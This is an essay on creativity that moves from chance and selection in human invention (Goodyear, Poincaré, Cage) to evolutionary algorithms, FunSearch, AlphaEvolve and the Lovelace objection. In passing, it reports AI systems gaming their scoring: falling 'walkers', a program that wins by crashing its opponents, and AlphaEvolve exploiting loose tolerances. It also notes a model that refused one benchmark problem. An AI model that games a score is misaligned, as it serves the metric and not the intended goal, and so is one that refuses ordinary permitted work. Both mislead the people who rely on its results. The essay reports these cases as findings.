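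Boden calls the results of an exhaustive search "R-random", meaning random relative to some purpose. The search follows a strict order, but that order has nothing to do with art. Exhaustive search and random recombination are alike in this sense, because neither the monkey's next key nor the thief's next number depends on what would be good.

### Following a plan to the letter

Gaut thinks that following a good plan is not creative either, even though each step is there because it leads to a good result. He proposes what he calls the ignorance principle, which is that if you are creative in making something, you cannot know precisely, before you start being creative, both what you are aiming at and how to achieve it, though you may know one of them. A chemist may know exactly which molecule to make but have to work out how, and a painter may know exactly how to handle oils but not yet know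 what the picture will be.

In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard argues that creativity is a kind of exploration, and that nobody can discover what they already know. Brainard's example is two carpenters who each build a dollhouse. The first follows every step of one of the most elaborate plans in a library guidebook. The second starts with only a vague idea of the house and works it out as she goes, trying things and adjusting them to her taste. Both dollhouses are beautiful and interesting, but only the second carpenter built hers creatively.

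Maria Kronfeldner argues for something similar, which she calls spontaneity. If you could foresee an idea completely at the start, you would already have it. This seems right, and it means that some blindness is unavoidable in any creative work, since a poet, for example, cannot aim at a particular line before thinking of it.

The ignorance principle explains why the first carpenter is not creative, but it does not cover the other cases. A third carpenter who nails boards together at random knows even less than the second about how the dollhouse will turn out, so she satisfies the principle, as do the typing monkeys. This is no objection to Gaut, who offers the principle only as a necessary condition, but it shows that ignorance is not what makes the second carpenter creative. She also has skill and taste, and she uses them to decide what to do next.

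Exhaustive search is harder to classify. Gaut counts algorithms among the "exact plans" that rule out creativity, because they tell you in advance what the outcome will be and how you will reach it. Many algorithms do not do this, as the Mandelbrot set shows. The padlock thief who tries every combination knows both the end and the means if the means is "try every number", but not if it is "dial 7316". Whether Gaut's principle rules out the thief's creativity therefore depends on how specifically we describe what the thief knows, and it is hard to see why the thief's creativity should depend on that.

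Brainard's explanation doesn't exclude the thief, who learns something when the lock opens. Brainard agrees that learning something new is not enough to make a person creative, and gives the example of a student who has just understood some chemistry from a textbook.

### Goodyear's rubber

David Novitz's recombination theory, which he set out in *Creativity and Constraint* (1999), gives chance a larger role. Novitz holds that a creative act recombines existing ideas, objects or techniques, either deliberately or by chance, in a way that surprises the community in which it happens and is of real value to people. He offered this as an alternative to Boden's account, which he thought put too much weight on conceptual spaces. Some discoverers have no well-developed style of thinking to explore or transform, and put things together until something works.

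Charles Goodyear is the usual example. Natural rubber melted in summer and went stiff in winter, and Goodyear spent much of the 1830s mixing it with one substance after another to try to fix this. According to the familiar story, in 1839 a piece of rubber he had treated with sulphur touched a hot stove and charred like leather instead of melting. This led to vulcanised rubber. Novitz counts the discovery as creative, but Gaut does not, because he thinks Goodyear owed it to trial and error and luck. Livingston sides with Novitz, since Goodyear found a new and effective means to an end.

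The disagreement may be less about creativity than about what Goodyear did. If he had worked down a list of chemicals until one passed a test, he would have been much like the padlock thief, and Gaut's verdict would be reasonable. But he had not been testing for charring. He had to see that stopping the charring at the right moment might produce rubber that withstood both heat and cold, and he then took years to find the right temperatures and times. Goodyear admitted that the discovery did not come from scientific chemistry, but he refused to call it an accident and credited close application and observation.

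On this account, Goodyear deserves credit for creativity mainly for what he made of the burnt rubber, and much less for the mixing that came before it. This is a problem for the recombination theory, or at least for its name, because if recombination can happen by chance, something else must distinguish Goodyear from the monkeys.

### In defence of chance

Boden thinks that creativity depends on constraints. She argues in her 1994 Templeton Lecture that without them thought would be "mere unstructured chaos", or at best a series of fleeting combinations that lead nowhere. But she also thinks that once there are constraints, chance is useful in at least two ways.

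Randomness can supply ideas that the thinker's habits would never have suggested. Boden mentions a jazz drummer whose neurological disease causes sudden tics. The tics have a medical cause but are random with respect to music, and the drummer turns them into rhythms that deliberate thought would not have produced. Boden also suggests that Mozart might conceivably have got ideas for a symphony by throwing dice, but would have assessed them as a musician. People who know a lot are better placed to use a stray idea because they have more in memory to connect it with. Scrabble players also use chance when they shuffle their tiles to see what words appear.

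Chance can also settle what the rules leave open. The rules of a sonnet or a harmony often allow several continuations, and Boden says that tossing a coin is then as good a way to decide as any. Her lecture describes a set of rules, published in 1981, for designing houses in the style of Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie Houses. The rules generate the forty or so that Wright designed, as well as new ones that experts place in the same style. Someone who followed the rules and tossed a coin at every choice would still get a Prairie House. A coin toss about fireplaces would change the design more than one about balconies, because the designer decides about fireplaces early and the rest of the plan depends on them, while balconies come late and affect little else.

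Some twentieth-century artists gave chance a larger role than this. In 1920 Tristan Tzara, a founder of Dada, published instructions for making a Dadaist poem. The poet cuts the words out of a newspaper article, shakes them gently in a bag, and copies them down in the order they come out. The method resembles the Lagado frame, but Tzara, unlike the frame's inventor, intended the absurdity. Hans Arp made collages that he described as arranged according to the laws of chance, supposedly by dropping torn paper onto a sheet and gluing the pieces where they fell. Several look so orderly that Arp probably moved the pieces afterwards or kept only the arrangements he liked.

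For the piano piece *Music of Changes* (1951), John Cage drew up charts of sounds, durations, dynamics and tempos, and chose among their entries by consulting the *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination. Tossing three coins six times gives one of 64 figures, and each figure corresponded to a place in a chart. In principle, Cage accepted whatever the coins gave him. If he disliked a result, he thought he should change his attitude rather than the music.

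Cage's *Music of Changes* is a difficult case for anyone who thinks that a creative person must pick out the good results, because Cage refused to pick. The natural reply is that he made his choices beforehand, when he decided what went into the charts, how many entries would be silences, and which questions would be settled by coin toss. If the coins had fallen differently, the piece would have had different notes and probably been no better or worse. So it is reasonable to credit Cage with the procedure and the general character of the music, but not with the particular sequence of notes. By the same reasoning, the credit for the musical dice game belongs to whoever composed the bars.

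Mathematicians sometimes use exhaustive search too. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, they used a computer to check each of well over a thousand map configurations. The theorem covers infinitely many maps, and the ingenuity lay in reducing them to a list short enough for a computer to check.

### What random recombination lacks

The randomness itself matters very little to whether a work seems creative. Lutz's random numbers came from a fixed calculation, but the sentences would seem just as creative if the numbers had come from radioactive decay, which physicists regard as truly random. A composer who gets an opening phrase from a throw of the dice, then spends a year working it into a symphony, has still written a creative symphony.

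The uncreative cases lack a judgement of what would be good that affects what the maker produces. The monkeys have no such judgement. The thief may have excellent judgement but does not use it, since which number is right depends only on the lock. The first carpenter used hers to choose a plan, then relied on the judgement of whoever drew it. This explanation covers both pure chance and pure routine, which neither the objection from luck nor the ignorance principle can do. It also explains why unlimited speed would not help, since working faster would not give the monkeys any judgement.

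It is not always obvious what should count as a judgement. A carpenter's sense of when a roof looks wrong is taste, while a padlock that opens for only one number has none. A chess program's formula for scoring positions is harder to classify, since it rejects bad moves much as a lock rejects wrong numbers, but it also affects which moves the program examines next.

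## Chance joined to selection

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré held that invention consists mostly of judging what is worth making. "Invention is discernment, choice," he wrote in *L'Invention Mathématique* (1908), known in English as "Mathematical Creation". Anyone can combine known mathematical objects in new ways, he argued, but the possible combinations are infinite and most are of no interest. The inventor makes only the few useful ones.

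He then worried that "choice" was the wrong word. It suggests a shopper examining samples one by one, but an inventor would have too many combinations to examine in a lifetime. He thought most of the useless combinations never enter the inventor's mind, so the inventor is like an examiner who sees only candidates who have passed an earlier exam.

Poincaré based his account of mathematical discovery on his own experience. He had spent two weeks trying to prove that functions of a certain kind could not exist. One night he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas colliding until pairs interlocked. By morning he had established that a class of these functions did exist. Later, as he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances with his mind on other things, he saw that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He concluded that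 his mind had kept working on the problem without his noticing.

Poincaré preferred to think that the unconscious mind forms combinations blindly and in great numbers, and that only those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach awareness. The alternative was that the unconscious mind has good judgement and forms only promising combinations. He admitted that he would hate to accept this, since it would make the unconscious mind superior to the conscious one. As evidence for his view, he noted that when one of his sudden ideas was false, it would nearly always have been elegant if true. This evidence is thin, and it fits the explanation he rejected about as well.

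Poincaré also saw that blind combination would face the same difficulty as the typing monkeys, because even an unconscious mind could not form every combination. He therefore supposed that the earlier conscious effort sets only certain ideas in motion, like atoms unhooked from a wall, and that every new combination includes at least one of them. On his account, judgement is used first to choose which ideas to set in motion and then to choose which combinations to keep.

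Poincaré thought that no machine, however perfect, could do this. He held that the rules for choosing are "felt rather than formulated", and he could not imagine a sieve that applied them mechanically. That was reasonable in 1908, when somebody had to state a rule before a machine could follow it. Trained neural networks don't need stated rules, so his argument no longer works as it stands. Whether any network chooses as well as a mathematician is a separate question, which we can test.

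### Keeping partial successes

Even very crude selection can make an enormous difference. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins asks how long a computer typing at random would take to produce Hamlet's line "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, counting spaces, and Dawkins allows 27 symbols (26 capital letters and the space), so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. Typing a billion strings a second, the computer would need, on average, about 27 trillion times the present age of the universe.

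Dawkins then changed the procedure. The computer starts with a random string and copies it many times, with occasional errors. It compares each copy with the target line, keeps the closest, however slight the resemblance, and copies that one. In one run the tenth generation was "MDLDMNLS ITJISWHRZREZ MECS P" and the thirtieth was "METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL". The computer reached the target in generation 43. Two other runs took 64 and 41 generations.

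Dawkins did not give his settings, but an example shows why this works. Suppose the computer makes 100 copies in each generation and replaces each character with a random one 5 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the copies will contain no change, so the computer almost never loses the best string so far. At first, when nearly every character is wrong, almost every generation brings an improvement. The last character takes the longest, about 20 generations, because each copy has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of correcting it without spoiling another.

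The errors are as random as before, but a partly correct attempt now counts as progress. The padlock thief would have the same advantage if each dial clicked at the correct digit. He would need at most 40 trials, ten for each dial, instead of up to 10,000.

The weasel program is a flawed model of creativity because its target is fixed in advance. The computer has the finished line in memory and could just print it. Dawkins himself called the example misleading in this respect, because evolution has no distant target. A poet also has no finished poem to compare drafts with.

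A score does not have to contain the answer, though. A program can measure how strong a bridge is without storing the best design. But selection can build on partial successes only if the score reveals them and they lead toward a solution. A proof checker can verify a whole proof or a separate lemma, but it cannot determine whether the lemma will help prove the theorem. For problems like that, something other than the score has to guide the search.

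### Whether human thought is blind

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that all real gains in knowledge, including those made through creative thought, come from blind variation and selective retention. The thinker produces variants without knowing which will succeed, then keeps the good ones. Campbell reasoned that a thinker who goes beyond what is known cannot tell beforehand what will work.

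Campbell never defined "blind" exactly, or "creativity" at all. His best-known follower has since tried to supply both definitions. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, gives each idea three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is how readily the idea comes to the thinker at the start. The second, u, is how useful it finally proves, and the third, v, is how far the thinker already knew that. The idea's creativity is then

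c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v),

so an idea must be original, useful and surprising, and a zero for any of these makes the whole product zero. An idea is "sighted" to the degree s = p × u × v, which is highest when it comes at once, works perfectly, and comes from someone who knew that it would. Blindness is the remainder, 1 − s. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 has a creativity of about 0.41 and a sightedness of only 0.045.

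It follows that very creative ideas must be blind. For c to reach 0.5, (1 − p)(1 − v) must be at least 0.5, which limits p × v to about 0.086. Every idea that scores 0.5 or more for creativity is therefore over 91 per cent blind. But this result comes from how Simonton defines the terms, and would be true however ideas arise in people's heads. Oddly, the definition also makes a useless idea (u = 0) completely blind, even if its author reasoned towards it with great care.

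Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, distinguishes three possible meanings of "blind". Variation is random, in one sense, if every variant is equally likely. It is unjustified if nobody knows in advance which variants are worth having. It is undirected if a variant's usefulness does not make it more likely to appear. Biologists mean "undirected" when they call mutations blind. Some mutations are more common than others, but not because they would help the organism.

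Kronfeldner argues that human guesses are directed. August Kekulé, for example, proposed in the 1860s that the benzene molecule is a ring. His knowledge of chemistry made some hypotheses much more likely to occur to him than others, and he used the same knowledge to judge the hypothesis once he had it. The standards by which he judged a guess therefore also made good guesses more likely. In evolution, by contrast, the causes of a mutation are unrelated to what will make it survive.

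Defenders of Campbell generally accept that knowledge guides guessing. Some reply that the guesses are still blind because they can turn out wrong. Kronfeldner agrees that they can, but thinks this makes the theory trivial, since hardly anyone believes that creative people are infallible. A more interesting reply is that the guidance itself comes from earlier trial and error. Kekulé's guesses were guided by chemistry he had learned from experiments that might have failed, just as the body a species has already evolved limits what it can evolve next. Kronfeldner answers that this explains where the knowledge came from, while the objection is that the knowledge now makes useful ideas more likely.

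Others turn to Poincaré and place the blind variation in the unconscious. If they were right, a longer break from a problem should bring more insights, because the unconscious would have more time to shuffle ideas. Kronfeldner cites experiments by Colleen Seifert and colleagues (1995) in which the length of the break made no difference. Insight became much more likely only when people had first got stuck and then came across a relevant clue by chance during the break. These results don't support the idea of an unconscious shuffle, though they don't rule it out.

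The two sides now disagree less than they seem to. Simonton concedes that it was a mistake to call the theory "Darwinian" and to equate "blind" with "random", neither of which Campbell had done. Kronfeldner thinks the remaining dispute is mostly about how to describe facts that both sides accept. Her useful point for this report is that no creative process can be sure beforehand of what will work, but processes differ greatly in how much a sense of what is good affects what they try.

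Selection in creative work may also differ from selection in evolution. Gabora (2013) argues that each sketch Picasso made for *Guernica* changed the criteria by which he judged the next, so he was not picking the best of a batch by a fixed standard.

### What a mindless process can design

A machine might create by blind variation even if people don't think that way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that natural selection is an algorithm, a series of steps so simple that none needs understanding. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring resemble their parents. Given enough time, these steps have produced eyes and wings, which are designs by any ordinary standard. An indignant Victorian critic summed up Darwin's theory as the claim that to make a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Dennett thinks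 the critic understood Darwin perfectly and that the claim is true.

Dennett applies the same reasoning to minds. A brain consists of cells that understand nothing, so understanding must arise from parts that lack it. If so, the fact that each of a machine's steps is mindless does not show that the machine is uncreative, because Kekulé's neurons were mindless too.

That answers one common objection well, but it does not establish that natural selection is creative, let alone that a machine imitating it is. Someone who denies that wind and waves can arrange stones on a beach creatively, because nobody is doing the arranging, can deny that natural selection produced the eye creatively for the same reason, while agreeing that the eye is superbly designed.

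Programmers have used Dennett's recipe since the 1960s. An evolutionary algorithm scores each design in a population, discards the worst, and replaces them with altered copies or mixtures of the best. Karl Sims's image-breeding system relied on a person's taste, but in 1994 he used a formula to choose instead. He evolved creatures made of blocks in a simulated physical world and scored them by how fast they moved over the ground. He hoped they would walk, but some of the winners were tall, stiff towers that covered ground quickly by falling over, and a few went further by somersaulting as they fell, so Sims had to give each creature time to collapse before he started measuring.

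*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) includes this story and dozens of others that researchers supplied from their own work. One team looked for ways a six-legged robot could walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. They assumed it could not walk without foot contact, but the algorithm found a gait in which the robot lay on its back and walked on its elbows. In a tournament of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, one program learned to place its mark extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent such a large board, crashed, and lost.

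The stories are anecdotes, and the collection favours surprising ones, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such things happen. They do refute the idea that an evolutionary algorithm can only return what its programmer had in mind. The programmer specified how to score solutions, and some that the programmer had never considered scored well. The radio receiver that Bird and Layzell evolved by accident is another example. Their test rewarded circuits for producing an oscillating output, and picking up a stray signal satisfied it as well as any other method.

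Goodyear saw that his charred rubber mattered, but these algorithms did not notice that they had found anything odd. Under Sims's score, a creature that invented a beautiful way of standing still would have earned nothing and died out. It took Bird and Layzell to see that a failed oscillator was an interesting radio. (Some later algorithms reward novelty itself, which changes this somewhat.)

### Language models as the source of variation

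Random changes work well enough on creatures made of blocks but badly on computer programs, because changing one character of a working program at random will usually break it. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2023, gets its variants from a language model instead.

Its best-known result concerns cap sets. In eight dimensions, the problem involves the 3⁸, or 6,561, points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be. There are about 10^1,975 possible collections, far too many to try them all. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points.

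FunSearch looks for a program that builds a large cap set, and does not search for the set directly. The researchers first wrote a simple routine that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. They left one part blank, the function that gives each point its priority. They also wrote an evaluator, which runs the routine and counts the points. FunSearch then repeats a short cycle:

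1. It picks two earlier versions of the priority function, favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the heading of a new version.
3. The language model writes the new version.
4. The evaluator runs it. Versions that crash or take too long go no further, and the others join the collection with their scores.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, or "islands", so that one early success does not take over the whole search. Periodically, it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts them with good programs from the rest. After roughly a million samples, it had a function that produced a cap set of 512 points.

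AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends FunSearch's method. It can edit whole programs of several hundred lines, works with stronger models, and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed around a million. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

Experiments have tested how much each half contributes. AlphaEvolve's developers ran it on two problems with parts switched off. The results were clearly worse when they gave the model the same starting program every time, so that nothing accumulated, and also worse when only a small language model wrote the changes. *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design with Large Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2024) likewise found that sampling many programs from a model without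 evolving them did much less well than combining sampling with evolution.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni et al., 2026), however, found that much simpler methods, such as repeatedly asking a model for a program and keeping the best, matched or beat elaborate evolutionary systems in three areas, including mathematical bounds. On the mathematical problems, the results depended mainly on how an expert had set up the search and on the subject knowledge in the prompt. If this holds up, the evolutionary part matters less as models improve, because a better model needs fewer rounds of correction.

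Another successor changes the model itself. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep training a language model while it works on a problem, using the scores of its own attempts. They improved on AlphaEvolve's bound for a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers. In Kronfeldner's terms, this is about as far from blind variation as possible without foresight, since high-scoring attempts directly change what the model proposes next. Even FunSearch is closer to Kekulé than to natural selection. Its model was trained on a great deal of human code and is shown the best programs so far, so useful changes are more likely than they would be by chance.

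### Whose judgement it is

In each of these systems, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring function, but working to somebody else's standard is compatible with creativity. Human mathematicians do not decide what counts as a proof, nor do engineers decide whether a bridge stands up. Creativity depends on choosing what to try next, and in FunSearch the language model largely makes that choice.

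People still make many of the judgements. They decided that cap sets were worth a million samples. When the FunSearch team read some of the winning programs for a related problem, they noticed a symmetry they had not known about, restricted the search to solutions that had it, and got a better result. People also have to check that high-scoring results serve the score's intended purpose, because the system optimizes only the score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* and found it very good at exploiting loopholes in the scoring, such as too much tolerance for approximate answers. Sims's falling tower exploited a loophole in the same way.

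Machines could do some of that judging. AlphaEvolve can already use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as how simple a program is. So it matters how good models are at judging, and several groups measured this in 2026.

The most favourable evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code, so programming skill could not decide the outcome. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each became the standard. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted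 as twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, needing about half as many hours of experiments. This is close to what Poincaré had in mind when he wrote that the inventor's real work is to eliminate useless combinations "or rather to avoid the trouble of making them". The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were few problems (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one), but even its lower end favours the model.

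Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing a problem as part of research taste, but they chose the problems themselves. They also wrote the scoring and picked tasks that give quick, clear feedback, conditions in which FunSearch also does well. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no sign of speeding up.

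Models do less well when they have to come up with the method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one newly published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This was only one comparison, and the standard was high because the human technique was good enough to publish.

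Language models also seem weaker at judging ideas before anyone has tried them. Researchers at Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and recorded which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and the team's estimate of about 77 per cent for another human researcher. The experts' own first ratings agreed with those of other researchers only 53 per cent of the time. This rose to 68 per cent after the team had them discuss their scores and kept only the ones they felt sure of. Because experts differ this much, a model's disagreement with them is weak evidence that it judges ideas badly.

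Instead of asking for opinions, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, written by six models from the literature as it stood in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, this method would give a low score to a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of, which is a drawback for studying creativity.

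The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks taken from its staff's work, which includes planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on these tasks. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard the group expects of an employee. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt, and fail to recognise which findings mattered most. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

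A model can fail at variation by staying with its first attempt, or at selection by preferring its own work to something better. Neither failure would do much harm inside FunSearch, which prompts the model for another version however it rates the last one, and whose evaluator counts the points in a cap set regardless of who wrote the program. Most research plans and graphics have no such evaluator, so a model working on them alone has to find the faults in its own drafts.

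## Whether a machine can originate anything

In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed, but never built, the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. In 1843 Ada Lovelace translated the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea's French account of the design as *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, and added notes longer than the article. Her notes contain the best-known objection to machine creativity. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

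Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, wrote in a 1998 essay for MIT Technology Review that Lovelace was perhaps the first to make creativity the essential difference between mind and machine. This reads a lot into the passage, in which Lovelace warned readers not to expect too much of one particular machine and did not mention creativity. In another note, she suggested that the engine might compose elaborate pieces of any length if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in the right form.

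Still, her remark suggests a general argument, which we can set out like this:

1. A machine does only what people order it to do.
2. Whatever people order it to do comes from them.
3. So nothing the machine does originates with the machine.

But a person can order a series of steps without knowing the result. Lovelace's longest example is a set of instructions for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many formulas. The engine calculates each new number from the ones it has already found, and at certain points its next step depends on whether a result is zero. Whoever prepares the cards orders every step but need not know any of the later numbers. Lovelace thought this was one of the engine's great merits. She imagined inventing arbitrary laws for series and getting results "we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she doubted this would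 be more than a philosophical amusement.

The results do not belong to the programmer merely because they follow from the instructions. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo published axioms for set theory from which, with a few later additions, almost all of modern mathematics follows. If everything that follows from what a person writes down originated with that person, Zermelo would have originated most of the mathematics of the past century.

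When Lovelace denied that the engine could originate anything, she can hardly have meant that it could not produce numbers nobody had seen, because she knew it could. She added that it has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". Presumably she meant that it could not think of a method or guess a theorem, which was probably true of the engine as Babbage designed it.

### Turing's replies

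Turing (1950) answered several versions of the objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. One version was that a machine can never do anything really new, and Turing replied that nobody can be sure their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". This fairly answers anyone who thinks an idea with sources cannot be original, but it does not show that machines originate anything. It also leaves out a difference between teaching and ordering, since a teacher who explains perspective does not specify the pupil's pictures.

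Turing disputed the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He said machines surprised him often, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected his critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book requires just as much of a creative act.

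The critics could have argued more simply that surprise is neither sufficient nor necessary for origination, because it mostly depends on how much the observer foresaw. A diner who adds up the bill wrongly will be surprised by the calculator's total, but the calculator has not originated anything. Turing himself had written a small program for the Manchester computer that returned a sixteen-figure number for any other it was given, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next. He mentioned it to make a different point, but it shows how easily a machine can be unpredictable. A woman's joke, meanwhile, is still her own even if her husband guesses exactly what it will be.

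Turing's better reply was that the objection depends on a fallacy. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. If that were true, there would be no merit in working consequences out, and a programmer would already know everything the program could produce. The operator in Claude's paper on the invariant subspace problem is a counterexample. It follows from axioms that mathematicians had used for about a century, yet none of them had found it. However, this shows only that the programmer did not already know the result. The British Museum algorithm, which searches exhaustively for proofs, also finds consequences that nobody knows, and few people would say it originates them.

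Turing also proposed making a machine that learns by programming something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. The education would rely partly on reward and punishment signals, which make the preceding behaviour more or less likely to recur. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it would be strange to insist that the machine did only what the teacher knew how to order it to do.

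Turing argued that a machine can learn even though some of its rules must stay fixed. The fixed rules describe how it will respond to anything that happens to it, and learning changes only less ambitious, temporary ones. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because Congress can change ordinary laws while the Constitution stays the same.

In the same paper, Turing compared ideas to neutrons entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, while in a large enough one it keeps growing. He thought most human minds resemble the small pile, since an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in return. A few minds respond with a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could do the same. He admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument. Still, it is a better way to think about origination than surprise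 is, because it concerns how much a system adds to what people put in.

### AARON's drawings

Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON is a harder case than a calculator, because Cohen wrote its rules and still did not know what it would draw. He was an established British painter when he began work on it, and he kept rewriting it for most of the rest of his life. He gave it rules for things like how limbs join a body, how plants branch, and what to do when one shape would overlap another. It did not learn from other people's pictures. Random numbers settled many of the details, but later choices also depended on what was already in the drawing, so a figure on the left could affect where the next one went.

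Someone who agrees with Lovelace can point out how much of AARON's work came from Cohen. AARON always drew people with two arms because its rules specified two. If Cohen wanted a new kind of subject, he had to write more code, and AARON could not get bored with its figures or look for another way to draw them.

But Cohen had never imagined most of AARON's drawings, so they did not come from him the way a dollhouse comes from whoever drew the plans. They also differ from the notes that John Cage chose by tossing coins, many of which he could have swapped for others without harm. AARON fitted each figure to the rest of its drawing without Cohen's intervention, and a figure moved to another drawing might end up in the middle of a tree.

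It therefore seems reasonable to consider the style of AARON's drawings separately from their arrangement. Lovelace's objection is right about the style, which originated with Cohen. But the arrangement of a particular drawing first came about when the program ran, and the fact that Cohen wrote the rules does not show that he also originated the arrangement. Who deserves credit for the drawing is a separate question. Producing the arrangement is still a modest kind of origination, because the program was applying Cohen's standards to a situation he never saw.

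### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a stricter standard than surprise. They complained that the Turing test encourages programmers to trick people into thinking a machine has a mind. An artificial agent passes their test if it produces something and its designer cannot explain how it did so. The output must not be a hardware fluke and, as Vice explains, must come from processes the agent can reproduce. Marks (2022), in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, stresses that unexpected results are not enough, because the programmer may be able to explain them afterwards.

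Turing's number program would fail this test, since Turing knew how it worked. AARON would fail too, because Cohen could in principle trace every line to a rule and a random number. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built BRUTUS, a program that wrote short stories about betrayal. They chose the theme because it was already known to be interesting and worked down to the details, so they could explain what made the stories interesting.

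Adding randomness does not help a program pass. Suppose a story generator picks its villain by drawing a random number. If it draws a seven and picks the seventh name on its list, the designer could not have predicted the villain but can fully explain the choice. If the number came from a fixed calculation, running the program again with the same seed will give the same villain. If it came from radioactive decay, the designer can record the number and enter it by hand next time. The decay may have no further explanation, but the program did not cause it.

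It is harder to say what *could* pass. People have no designer, so testing a person would require a stand-in for the designer, such as a neuroscientist with a complete record of the person's brain. If our ideas have ordinary physical causes, a neuroscientist with unlimited knowledge and time could explain how Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, and Shakespeare would fail the test. Bringsjord has a partial answer, since he co-wrote a book arguing that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can compute. But even if that is true, human thought could still be explainable.

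If the designer instead has only the knowledge and time of a real designer, the test looks too easy. Fernandez (2025), in *Emerging Ideas*, notes that the detailed workings of machine-learning systems are mysterious even to their developers. A language model might therefore pass by writing a dull limerick. If researchers later discovered how the model had found its rhymes, the same limerick would no longer pass, although the way the model wrote it would not have changed.

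Fernandez also explains why such a test is appealing. Results seem creative to us when we can't predict how or when a set of rules will lead to them, and writing out the procedure removes some of the mystery. Because somebody has to specify the procedure a computer follows, a computer's work may seem less creative than a person's even if the two processes are equally good.

The AI researcher Mark Riedl, who expressed doubts about the original test in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Turing Test of Computer Intelligence Is Too Easy*, proposed a replacement in 2014. A human judge asks the machine for something, such as a story, that meets conditions the judge chooses, and then decides whether the result meets them. A machine can pass this version, but the judge evaluates only the product, so passing does not show where the product originated.

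### Programming and training

Trained networks matter more to Lovelace's argument than random numbers do. In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Langland-Hassan accepts something like her objection for older programs. He argues that if a computer follows a programmer's list of if-then rules, the programmer must already have had all the interesting outputs in mind, so the novelty lies in the list. AARON and the Mandelbrot set are counterexamples to this claim, which looks like the fallacy Turing described, but his argument about neural networks does not depend on it.

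His example is a network that learns to recognise goats. The computer trains it much as it trains a language model, by adjusting the weights of the network's connections, but with labelled pictures instead of text. After thousands or millions of rounds, the network can recognise goats in pictures it was not trained on. Nobody has given it a rule for doing this, and the rule it has acquired may be impossible to put into words.

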